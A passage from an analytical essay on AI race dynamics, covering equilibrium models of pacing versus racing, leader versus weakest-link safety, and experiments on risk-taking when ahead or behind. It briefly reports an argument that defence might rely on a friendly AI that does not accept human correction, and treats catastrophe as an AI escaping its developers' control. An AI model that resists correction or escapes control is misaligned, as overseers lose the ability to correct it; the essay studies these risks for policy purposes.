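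λₑ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra growth that both firms get by racing instead of pacing. They can sustain pacing only if their loss from the danger is at least that large.

With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the effective hazard is 0.9, pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4 and racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345, so pacing is an equilibrium. But racing is an equilibrium too, because it remains one until the effective hazard exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, which here is 1:

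| Effective hazard | In this example | Is racing for ever an equilibrium? | Is the pacing strategy an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | No | Yes |

The higher cutoff is the growth that a leader gives up by slowing down alone. It doesn't depend on β, because the rival's progress hurts the leader by the same amount whether or not the leader slows down. If the rival is certain to race, the leader will slow down for a while only if the danger harms it by more than this cutoff. If the harm falls between the two cutoffs, slowing down makes sense only if the rival slows down too.

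Suppose the leader in the example is exactly on the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it slows to the speed of safety, its rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. Racing from the start is worth 0.345 times the leader's initial rate of profit. Slowing down is worth 0.370 times that rate if both firms pace once they are level, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to race again. The leader should therefore slow down in the first case and race from the start in the second, although its capability, its preferences and the danger are the same in both.

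This complicates the leader rule. Only the leader's position creates danger here, but the leader's caution depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. The follower's current behaviour may reveal little about that, because the follower races in both the pacing and the racing equilibrium. A follower that is racing to close the gap might still be willing to pace once it is level, and a leader that took the racing as proof of bad faith could miss the better outcome.

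The table also implies that a milder danger can lead to a worse result. If the hazard above the threshold is always 0.4, racing for ever is an equilibrium and pacing isn't, and a race that never ends will eventually cause a catastrophe. The firms accept this because they care much less about the distant future than about the present. If the hazard is 1.1, the reverse is true, and two firms that pace along the threshold face no danger.

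Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, so a constant hazard of 0.9 moves from the middle row of the table to the bottom one. More patient firms are also more likely to pace. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as the firms can race. Safety research alone may therefore not prevent racing if each firm expects the other to race.

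Cooperation between firms doesn't always benefit everyone else, either. When profits grow fast enough, with α greater than *r* plus the hazard, two firms can take turns racing above the safety threshold, with one holding back while the other races. The threat of an all-out race keeps them to the arrangement, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Both firms have agreed to run a risk that also falls on people who get none of the profits, though the arrangement might look like restraint from the outside because one firm is always pausing.

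### Capabilities that rivals can't see

A firm can promise to pace and then race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed lag *L* between developing a system and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the system. A firm that breaks its promise goes unnoticed for *L* units of time and builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival can then start racing too, but neither firm can exceed speed 1, so the rival can't close the gap while the first firm keeps racing.

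In the middle region, if the hazard never reaches the higher cutoff, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas give a longest workable lag of about 0.61 units, a little over half the average time that a race above the threshold would take to end in catastrophe. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09 units, a twentieth of the average time at that hazard. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is only just great enough to make pacing worthwhile. The length of the lag makes no difference outside the middle region, since pacing is always impossible below the lower cutoff and always possible at or above the higher one.

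The paper suggests that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems. This seems more favourable to transparency than the earlier paper's result, in which faster news could destroy a joint stop. The results differ because both firms in the later model know that their rival is rational. If they doubted it, shortening the lag might help less reliably.

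In this version, a system produces neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. This simplifies the mathematics but ignores the possibility that a powerful system could cause a catastrophe inside the laboratory. If it could, a long lag before deployment would conceal an existing danger as well as a growing lead, and neither the rival nor the public would know how far the frontier was above the safety threshold.

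### Races in which waiting allows learning

In both of these models, a firm learns nothing by pausing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, describes states that understand a technology better the longer they wait. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up in each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deployment is perfectly safe at the highest level, but below that level either state's deployment can cause a disaster, so this race doesn't follow the leader rule.

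Learning explains why a close race between very hostile states can be safer than one with a clear leader. In one of the paper's examples, a trailing state that deploys the best version it can build runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster. If it catches up before deploying, it can deploy an equally powerful version at a 1 per cent risk, because it now understands that version better. A state that hates losing may accept the 11 per cent risk while it is behind but choose the safer version once it is level.

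The leader's choice also depends on how cautious it expects its rival to be if the rival catches up. In another example, with less hostile states, deploying the most powerful version available carries a high risk, while the weaker version always carries a risk of 5 per cent. When the high risk is between about 17 and 20 per cent, two states that are level would both deploy the most powerful version, so a leader deploys the weaker one straight away to win before its rival can catch up. Above about 20 per cent, two level states would both choose the weaker version, so the leader has less to fear from its rival catching up, and it waits.

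In the same example, partial progress in safety could raise the overall chance of disaster. If research lowered the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 per cent, both states would deploy it at every stage. These results describe the safest equilibrium found for each level of risk, so the outcome could be worse if the states failed to coordinate.

### What limits these results

Both 2026 models have only two firms. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for more firms if each can see all the others, but trust is probably harder to maintain among more firms. If five rivals are each 90 per cent likely to stop when the others do, and their decisions are independent, the leader faces a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them carries on.

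The firms in both models care only about profits, so all they stand to lose in a catastrophe is their own future earnings. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the losses to society. A developer that does care might slow down at levels of danger where the firms in the model would race. But a government that wants military superiority, or a founder who wants to be first regardless of the consequences, might behave more like the crazy type than like a patient investor. The firms in the models also agree on how dangerous the technology is at every level. Real developers disagree about this, sometimes greatly, and a leader can't rely on the threat of a shared catastrophe to restrain a rival that doesn't believe in it.

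*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety progress comes from outside the race at a rate, *g*, that no firm can change, so a firm can be careful only by going more slowly. In reality the leading developers do much of the safety research themselves. A leader that paused might move its staff and computing power to safety work and raise *g*, which would make pacing more attractive to both firms. But a pause could also lower *g* if researchers need the newest systems to find out what is wrong with them. How long a leader needs to wait would depend on which effect is stronger, and the models can't show this because they fix *g* in advance.

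## When developers behind the leader add risk of their own

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that trails its rival creates no danger itself. *Racing to Ruin* justifies this by assuming that disaster strikes at some unknown level of technology, which is the same for both firms. If the leader passes a level without disaster, that level is safe, and a follower that reaches it later runs no risk.

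The leader's caution determines the risk for everyone if the danger depends only on the level of technology. If the danger also depends on how each developer trains, tests and guards its system, a careful lab reaching the dangerous level safely is only weak evidence that a careless lab will too. Each developer that reaches that level then adds a risk of its own, and the leader's caution lowers only the first of these risks.

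### Three labs reach the same level

Suppose AI systems become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, and three labs reach it one after another. Lab A arrives first and has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Lab B has a 20 per cent chance, and Lab C, the least careful, has a 40 per cent chance. If only the first lab to reach that level adds risk, the total risk is 10 per cent. If all three add risk and their risks are independent, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432, so the total risk is 56.8 per cent.

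The truth may lie in between. Let *q* be the probability that a safe first crossing protects everyone from whatever the later labs do. A catastrophe then happens if A fails, or if A succeeds without protecting anyone and B or C fails. The chance that at least one of B and C fails is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52, so the total risk is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.52 × (1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.468(1 − *q*).

At *q* = 0.5 this is 33.4 per cent. The leader rule holds exactly only at *q* = 1.

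| *q* | Total risk | Fall in risk if A halves its chance of failure | Fall in risk if C halves its chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.8% | 2.4 points | 14.4 points |
| 0.5 | 33.4% | 3.7 points | 7.2 points |
| 0.9 | 14.7% | 4.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 1 | 10% | 5 points | 0 points |

Halving A's chance of failure achieves more than halving C's only if *q* is above about 0.71. This comparison favors C a little, because C has much more carelessness to remove. If each lab's chance of failure is cut by the same number of percentage points, the cut to A's achieves more once *q* is above about 0.19. Either way, someone deciding which lab to make more careful needs some estimate of *q*.

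The order of arrival also affects the risk only through *q*. If C arrives first and *q* is 0.5, the risk rises from 33.4 to 48.4 per cent. If *q* is zero, the risk is 56.8 per cent whoever arrives first, so a careful lab does not reduce it by winning.

The 56.8 per cent figure depends on the failures being independent, which they may not be. Labs that use similar methods could all miss the same flaw. In the extreme case, B fails whenever A does, and C fails whenever B does. With *q* at zero, the total risk is then 40 per cent, which is C's own chance of failure and matches the weakest-link rule.

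### What could make a safe first arrival protect everyone

A's system might defend the world against B's and C's. It could, for instance, repair weaknesses in software before a worse-behaved system exploits them, or help develop treatments for engineered diseases. A would have the most capable system, at least for a while, and could run it on a larger scale.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that some abilities favour the attacker so strongly that having a better system doesn't make up for it. Even an excellent model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. If progress also reaches a ceiling, the leader's performance advantage disappears, and the outcome depends entirely on whether the ability favours attack or defence.

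*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI often favours attack. Defenders of a power grid or water system have to find every weakness, because an attacker needs only one. The paper also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, an expensive American Cold War programme to intercept nuclear missiles, which never produced a reliable shield. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the overall balance between attack and defence as an open question, partly because tools that find software flaws help both sides. But it mentions a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

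So *q* probably differs for each kind of attack, and the defences have to hold against all of them. If they have an 80 per cent chance of holding against cyberattacks and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of holding against engineered diseases, they have only a 40 per cent chance of holding against both.

Another obstacle is that people might not trust a well-behaved system enough to let it do what defence requires. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) lists this lack of trust alongside limited resources and the attacker's advantage. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The options he thinks might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on a friendly AI that doesn't accept correction from humans. Either would require much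 more of a leading lab than caution.

A could instead share its safety methods, which would make the later crossings less dangerous without requiring A to defend against them. If the methods halved B's and C's chances of failure, the total risk would drop from 56.8 to 35.2 per cent even with *q* at zero. Time could have a similar effect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let the safety threshold rise steadily, so a level that was dangerous when the leader reached it may be harmless by the time a follower does. But a follower benefits from this progress only if it can use the new methods and chooses to.

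*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much this could matter in a simulated race between two countries. The follower starts six months behind, and its safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed. In one version, the first country to complete its development ends the danger from both. In the others, each country's development remains dangerous until that country completes it.

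| Chance of catastrophe | First arrival ends the danger | Both continue to completion | Both continue, and the follower adopts half the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research | 29% | 94% | 47% |

A year's pause by the leader cuts the risk by 51 points if the leader's arrival protects everyone, but by only 5 points if it doesn't. In the second case, sharing restores most of the lost benefit. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, so the difference between the columns is more informative than any single number.

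Safety tools are hard to share because the same work often makes systems both safer and more capable. Blomquist and colleagues warn that governments may therefore keep the tools private to protect a technological advantage, even if everyone would be safer with them. Only a few institutions have the expertise to use them. And if the tools slow development, C may decline to use them, since it is a problem precisely because it takes little care.

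The remaining possibility is that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can stop everyone else from developing dangerous systems, which would bring *q* close to 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that it is not obvious that the winner would gain one. The hope of gaining one could also make the first crossing more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly all of the prize, and finds what it calls a "suicide region", where competition drives firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. If haste raised A's chance of failure from 10 to 35 per cent, the world would be slightly worse off than with a careful A and *q* at 0.5, even if protection after A's success were certain.

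### A race in which the hazards add up

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan gives the leader no special role. Three labs develop AI in parallel, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stood to earn. One lab's arrival does not protect against the risk from the others, so *q* is effectively zero.

Adding the three labs' hazards is equivalent to multiplying their chances of avoiding catastrophe. If *H* is the cumulative hazard (the hazard summed over time), the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). In the earlier example, failure chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 correspond to cumulative hazards of about 0.11, 0.22 and 0.51, which add up to 0.84 and again give a 56.8 per cent chance of catastrophe.

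The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research, a constant share it chooses for capability research, and the rest to serve customers. Having a system of a given capability adds hazard every month, and each step in training a more capable one adds more. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

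A lab that slows down therefore reaches each level with more knowledge but spends longer there. At racing speed, another month of delay removes about 0.11 of cumulative hazard through extra knowledge and adds about 0.03 through longer exposure, so delay is worthwhile on balance. Two forces still push the labs to hurry:

- The *hazard externality* arises because a catastrophe at one lab would destroy three labs' earnings, while the lab that causes it counts only its own third of the loss.
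- The contest is for a commercial prize worth half of everything the labs stand to earn. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to it by 2.5.

Let *N* be the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of the labs' total earnings and κ the strength of the advantage from a head start. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint earnings, the labs accept another month of delay whenever it cuts cumulative hazard by at least *r*. One of them will win the prize in any case, so as a group they gain nothing from the contest. A lab that chooses for itself accepts the delay only if the cut is at least

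*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083, which is 33 times what the common rule requires.

| | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
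| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Development still finishes under the common rule, despite the tiny research share, because each lab's computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay completion by at most a year, the lowest risk it could achieve would be 47 per cent.

Gan takes the inputs of 18 months and 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets κ so that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, which largely guarantees that the contest looks important. The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 per cent. The two forces reinforce each other, since a lab that ignores two-thirds of the loss gives three times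 as much relative weight to anything it gains from speed.

### What one careful lab achieves

Suppose only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 per cent. The other two respond by cutting their shares from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This fall is only 27 per cent of the reduction the labs would achieve if the rule bound all three. Most of the fall comes from the restrained lab nearly eliminating its own third of the hazard. Even if its rivals hadn't slowed at all, the risk would have fallen to about 61 per cent, according to the model's formulas.

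Milder restraint does only slightly better by this measure. If one lab cuts its research share to 5 per cent, the risk falls to 65 per cent. It would fall to 40 per cent if all three labs did the same, so the one lab achieves 28 per cent of the possible reduction. When hazards add up, one lab's care can remove little more than that lab's share of the risk, whereas under the leader rule it could in principle remove nearly all of it.

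In some cases a leader's caution can increase the total risk, and when it slows down can matter as much as whether it does. In Gan's two-country simulation, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe, considered alone, from 75 to 65 per cent, but raises the world's risk from 80 to 97 per cent, even if the first arrival ends the danger. The ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff period, when systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up with a dangerous system of its own. The follower's contribution to the world's risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. A steadier policy, which holds the leader's research share at 5 per cent throughout and raises its safety share to 25 per cent, cuts the world's risk to 41 per cent.

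Gan repeats the three-lab model's main calculations with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent, but the gap shrinks from 69 to 21 percentage points. A racing lab now requires a hazard cut about seven times as large as the common rule does, instead of 33 times. Removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 per cent if it is removed second, so on average the hazard externality accounts for more than half. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed research share of 50 per cent. The other two forces would then make them race even harder.

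That limit is awkward for the calibration, because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. But those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so one would expect them to be lower.

In the calibrated cases, the risk rises from 53 per cent with two labs to 81 per cent with four or five. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't by itself add hazard when all the labs keep the same research share. If each new lab brings its full hazard, the labs may respond by racing less hard, but the total risk still rises as Gan increases the number of labs from one to five.

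Extra safety work doesn't solve the problem either, unless something also limits speed. If every lab has to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety, they all move the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4 per cent. Gan uses this result to argue that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, wouldn't slow the race.

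More surprisingly, complete openness would slow the labs to the common rule's pace without anyone forcing them to. If every lab published its findings about capabilities at once, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also move everyone's arrival and everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so a lab would weigh the two as the common rule does. Gan presents this as an ideal case. Delayed publication or secret research would bring back part of the incentive to race, and foreign rivals could read the findings too.

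The model has other limits. Each lab chooses one research share for the whole period, so labs can't react to each other's progress as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. They don't choose their safety effort, and income from customers along the way doesn't affect their decisions. Computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever they do. In the main race all three labs stay level, so the model can't show how a lab behaves when it is far ahead. It does show how much less a careful lab can accomplish if its rivals' systems are dangerous too.

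### Which rule fits which harm

Gan interprets the catastrophe as *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers didn't intend and escapes their control. The openness result therefore leaves out possible misuse of the published findings by criminals or hostile states. Misalignment and misuse cause harm in different ways, and the developer whose care matters most can differ between them.

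The leader rule fits best when the risk is losing control of the most advanced system. If only the newest systems can evade human control, the developer that runs them decides how much testing and supervision they get. In the two-country simulation, 67 of the 80 points of risk in a full-speed race come from the leader's system, assuming the danger ends with the first arrival. The rule fits less well as followers build systems with the same abilities, because each follower then has to keep control of its own system.

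Misuse of widely available models is closer to the weakest-link rule. Someone planning an attack can choose among all the models that are capable enough, and will probably pick the one with the weakest safeguards. If *L* is the capability needed for the attack, the relevant level of safety is

*S* = the lowest care among developers whose capability is at least *L*.

The three labs used to define the leader rule have capabilities of 10, 9 and 7 and care of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. If the attack needs a capability of 9.5, only the leading lab has a suitable model and *S* is 0.7, as under the leader rule. If it needs only 6, all three labs have one and *S* is 0.3. For any fixed *L*, the leader rule holds only until a less careful follower reaches that level. *S* then falls, even if the follower hasn't overtaken anyone. A model that anyone can download makes this worse, because its developer can't recall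 the copies if the safeguards prove inadequate.

Defences against misuse can follow still other rules. A vaccine is a best-shot good if everyone can get it, since one good design is enough. Repairing software is closer to weakest-link, because a published repair doesn't protect operators who fail to install it. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends spreading technologies that mainly help defenders and restricting those that could cause a catastrophe and mainly help attackers. This is sensible when the two kinds can be separated, but often they can't be, as with tools that find software flaws, which help both attackers and defenders.

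Stealing the leader's model weights can give another developer the leader's capability. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. If the least careful of the three labs stole the leader's weights, that lab's capability would jump from 7 to 10 while its care stayed at 0.3. It would then be tied with the leader, and under the cautious convention for ties, total safety would fall from 0.7 to 0.3. The leader's testing, however thorough, would offer little protection against a thief who removed the safeguards.

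While only the leader has a system worth stealing, the risk of theft depends on how careful the leader is about security. Once several labs have such systems, a thief can target the least secure. Gan's two-country simulation gives some idea of how better security might reduce the risk. At the start, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, though Gan infers this figure from the scenario's other assumptions rather than measuring it. Halving the rate of spread allows the leader to pause for about 15 months instead of 12 without losing its lead. The risk then falls from 29 to 18 per cent, if the first arrival ends the danger. This calculation covers only ideas that leak gradually. Stolen weights would close the gap at once, leaving the leader no time to pause.

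## Experiments on how people behave when ahead or behind

In the race models, a developer decides how careful to be by weighing what it stands to gain and lose. People may not decide this way, so researchers have also put volunteers into simplified races. How followers behave matters for the leader rule because a follower that cuts corners to catch up may become the next leader.

### A game in which shortcuts spread

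The main experiment uses a version of a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) introduced in *To regulate or not*. Two developers race to complete a fixed number of steps. In every round, each developer chooses either Safe, which costs money and moves it one step, or Unsafe, which is free and moves it *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. Each round brings in some income, and the first to finish wins a large prize *B*, which the two share if they tie. A developer that chooses Unsafe may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains. The chance is *p* if it always chooses Unsafe and half of *p* if it does so half the time. In the basic game, its rival loses nothing from the disaster.

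Han and colleagues simulate a population in which players tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than assuming that players find the best strategy by reasoning. When the prize is so large that income along the way hardly matters, two thresholds determine the outcome.

Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones and reach it *s* times as fast, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. The developers would therefore earn more as a group by all being safe if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

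The other threshold shows when safety spreads by imitation. Suppose a player's opponent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe player gets half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one, an average of *B*/4. An unsafe player gets the whole prize or half of it, an average of 3*B*/4, and gets it *s* times as fast if no disaster happens. Safe play does better only if

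*B*/4 > (1 − *p*) × *s* × 3*B*/4, which simplifies to *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If shortcuts make development 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, all the developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe play still takes over. With five developers the upper threshold rises to 94 per cent, because a single unsafe player can beat all the careful ones. Below 33 per cent, even as a group the developers earn more by taking shortcuts, though this doesn't count any harm to people outside the race.

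The result also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) find that developers act unsafely much less often when a few of them have far more competitors than the rest. They suggest that regulators could influence the whole population through those few. Those developers have this influence because of their connections, whether or not they are ahead.

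### The 2026 experiment

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each taking the role of a technology company. They received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices.

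From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the other player did. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The rules were otherwise the same for all three groups. The table shows what a player could expect to earn from simple strategies and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

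| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 units | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 units | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict their play. Neither prediction held up. The difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups was negligible, at about 0.03 standard deviations. At 90 per cent, people still chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though two players who always did so could expect to earn only about a ninth as much as two safe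 players.

The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its members chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the groups played in different months and 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

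### Position and the rival's last move

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Their best-known findings come from this exploratory stage and therefore need confirmation in a new experiment.

The clearest pattern is that players seemed to copy their rival's last move. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the figure falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance, so some of the apparent copying may come from lasting differences between pairs.

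The effect of position is less robust than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. If a level player had a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe, a player one step ahead would have a 43 per cent chance and a player one step behind 57 per cent. This result is only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant (*p* = 0.113) if the regression leaves out each player's opening move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates instead link a bigger lead to more Unsafe play.

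One likely reason is that everyone starts level and nobody has more talent or computing power. Players can only get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often, and a lead of one step always means two more Unsafe choices than the rival. The leaders are therefore the people who have taken more risks so far, and some of them will keep taking them. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Under these rules the winner has to be the less careful player, so only the size of that gap is informative.

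The setback rule also gives laggards a reason to take risks besides fear of losing. A player who is certain to lose can't suffer a setback, so choosing Unsafe earns 1.4 extra units a round without any risk. For a player who is certain to win a ten-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, each Unsafe choice adds 6 percentage points to the chance of a setback and loses the player about 7 units on average. A purely selfish player would therefore take more risk when far behind. A real developer that trails its rival can still suffer a setback if its own system is dangerous.

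In the reanalysis, attitude to risk, measured by the gamble people chose, was again almost uncorrelated with how often they played Unsafe (−0.015). But position and the rival's behaviour also leave most of the variation from round to round unexplained. The fullest regression scores only 0.04 on a measure of fit where 0.2 to 0.4 would be excellent.

### Tournaments and simulated players

An older laboratory experiment, reported in Nieken and Sliwka (2010), *Risk-taking tournaments*, also measured risk-taking directly. Two contestants each chose between a safe and a risky strategy, and one of them could start with a lead. The paper's model predicts that risk-taking depends on the size of the lead and on how strongly the results of the two contestants' risky strategies are correlated. Participants mostly behaved as the model predicted.

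The second condition matters because, when the two gambles are independent, a leader can protect its position by playing safe while the laggard takes a chance. If the gambles succeed or fail together, the leader can instead copy the laggard's gamble and stay in front either way. Two AI developers betting on the same risky training method would be in roughly that position. The older experiment, like the 2026 one, found that position matters, but it gives no general reason to expect a leader to be cautious.

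Pham and colleagues also had language models play the race. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when last, which resembles the pattern in people. When the prompt described its company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63 per cent) than in last place (50 per cent). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 per cent of the time in any position unless the prompt assigned it an attitude to risk. In a separate test, another small model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Simulated players are a poor substitute for more experiments with people.

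### Who leads next

Followers can take the lead through carelessness only if they take more risk than the leader and the risk makes them faster. The 2026 experiment provides modest evidence that followers take more risk, at least when both players have been playing safe. It provides no evidence about whether risk makes them faster, because its rules fixed the speed advantage at 50 per cent. Shortcuts in real AI development might increase speed by much less than that, or by more.

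Even with that advantage, followers in the experiment catch up slowly. If the 43 and 57 per cent figures applied in every round, the follower would gain only about 0.07 steps per round on a leader one step ahead. The lead would take about nine rounds to halve, which is the length of an average race. Chance and early recklessness probably decided more of these races than desperate risk-taking by players who had fallen behind.

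The game's incentives still make unconditional caution hard to sustain. A player who always chooses Safe loses to one who chooses Unsafe in the first round and then copies its opponent, because the first Unsafe choice puts the second player half a step ahead for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that choice carries a 10 per cent chance of a setback but raises the player's expected payoff from 59 units to about 99. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium once players can use such strategies. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the only equilibrium in their simplified version of the game is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent.

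In this experiment, the leader has always taken more risks than its rival, so the leader rule and the weakest-link rule identify the same player. They also did so in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the two firms differed only in restraint. But if a lab leads because it has better researchers or more computing power, we can infer little from its care today about the care of a rival that might overtake it by cutting corners. To find out how people behave with that kind of lead, researchers would need to give randomly chosen players a head start.

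The tendency to copy may matter more than the tendency to catch up, because a follower can do harm without taking the lead if the leader copies its shortcuts. Copying can also help the leader, since a Safe move by one player tends to follow a Safe move by the other. A careful leader might therefore improve the habits of whoever overtakes it. But each player's choices depend on the whole history of the race, so these regressions can't prove that one move caused the next.

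### Private setbacks and shared catastrophes

In the experiment, a setback hurts only the unsafe winner. The game therefore lacks the hazard externality in Gan's model, where each lab ignores its rivals' losses, so it may understate the pressure to race. But some people who gamble freely with their own £2 might hesitate to endanger strangers, and the game can't measure that hesitation because it has no bystanders.

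In a supplement to their original paper, Han and colleagues examine shared disasters, which an unsafe developer causes and which also destroy some or all of a safe rival's earnings. If the final prize is what matters, both thresholds stay the same, because a safe player who is losing the race has almost nothing left to lose. The assumption that the loser has so little at stake suits a commercial failure much better than a catastrophe, which could kill the losing developer's staff along with everyone else.

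If the race is so long that income along the way matters more than the prize, sharing the disaster makes unsafe play more common. With the usual costs and benefits and no chance of anyone detecting the shortcuts, the strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival spreads once the risk exceeds 25 per cent if disasters are private, or 50 per cent if they are fully shared. When disasters are shared, careful players suffer from their rivals' disasters too, so being careful gives them less of an advantage.

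Companies and governments also differ from individual volunteers playing for a few pounds. They have staff who can object and investors who can press for speed, and a decision to cut corners may take months and involve many people. Participants in the experiment had two minutes per move and could see their rival's exact progress, earnings and accumulated risk. A real developer often has to guess whether its rival is cutting corners, so it may respond to a shortcut the rival never took.

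## Who leads, by how much, and which labs and states that singles out

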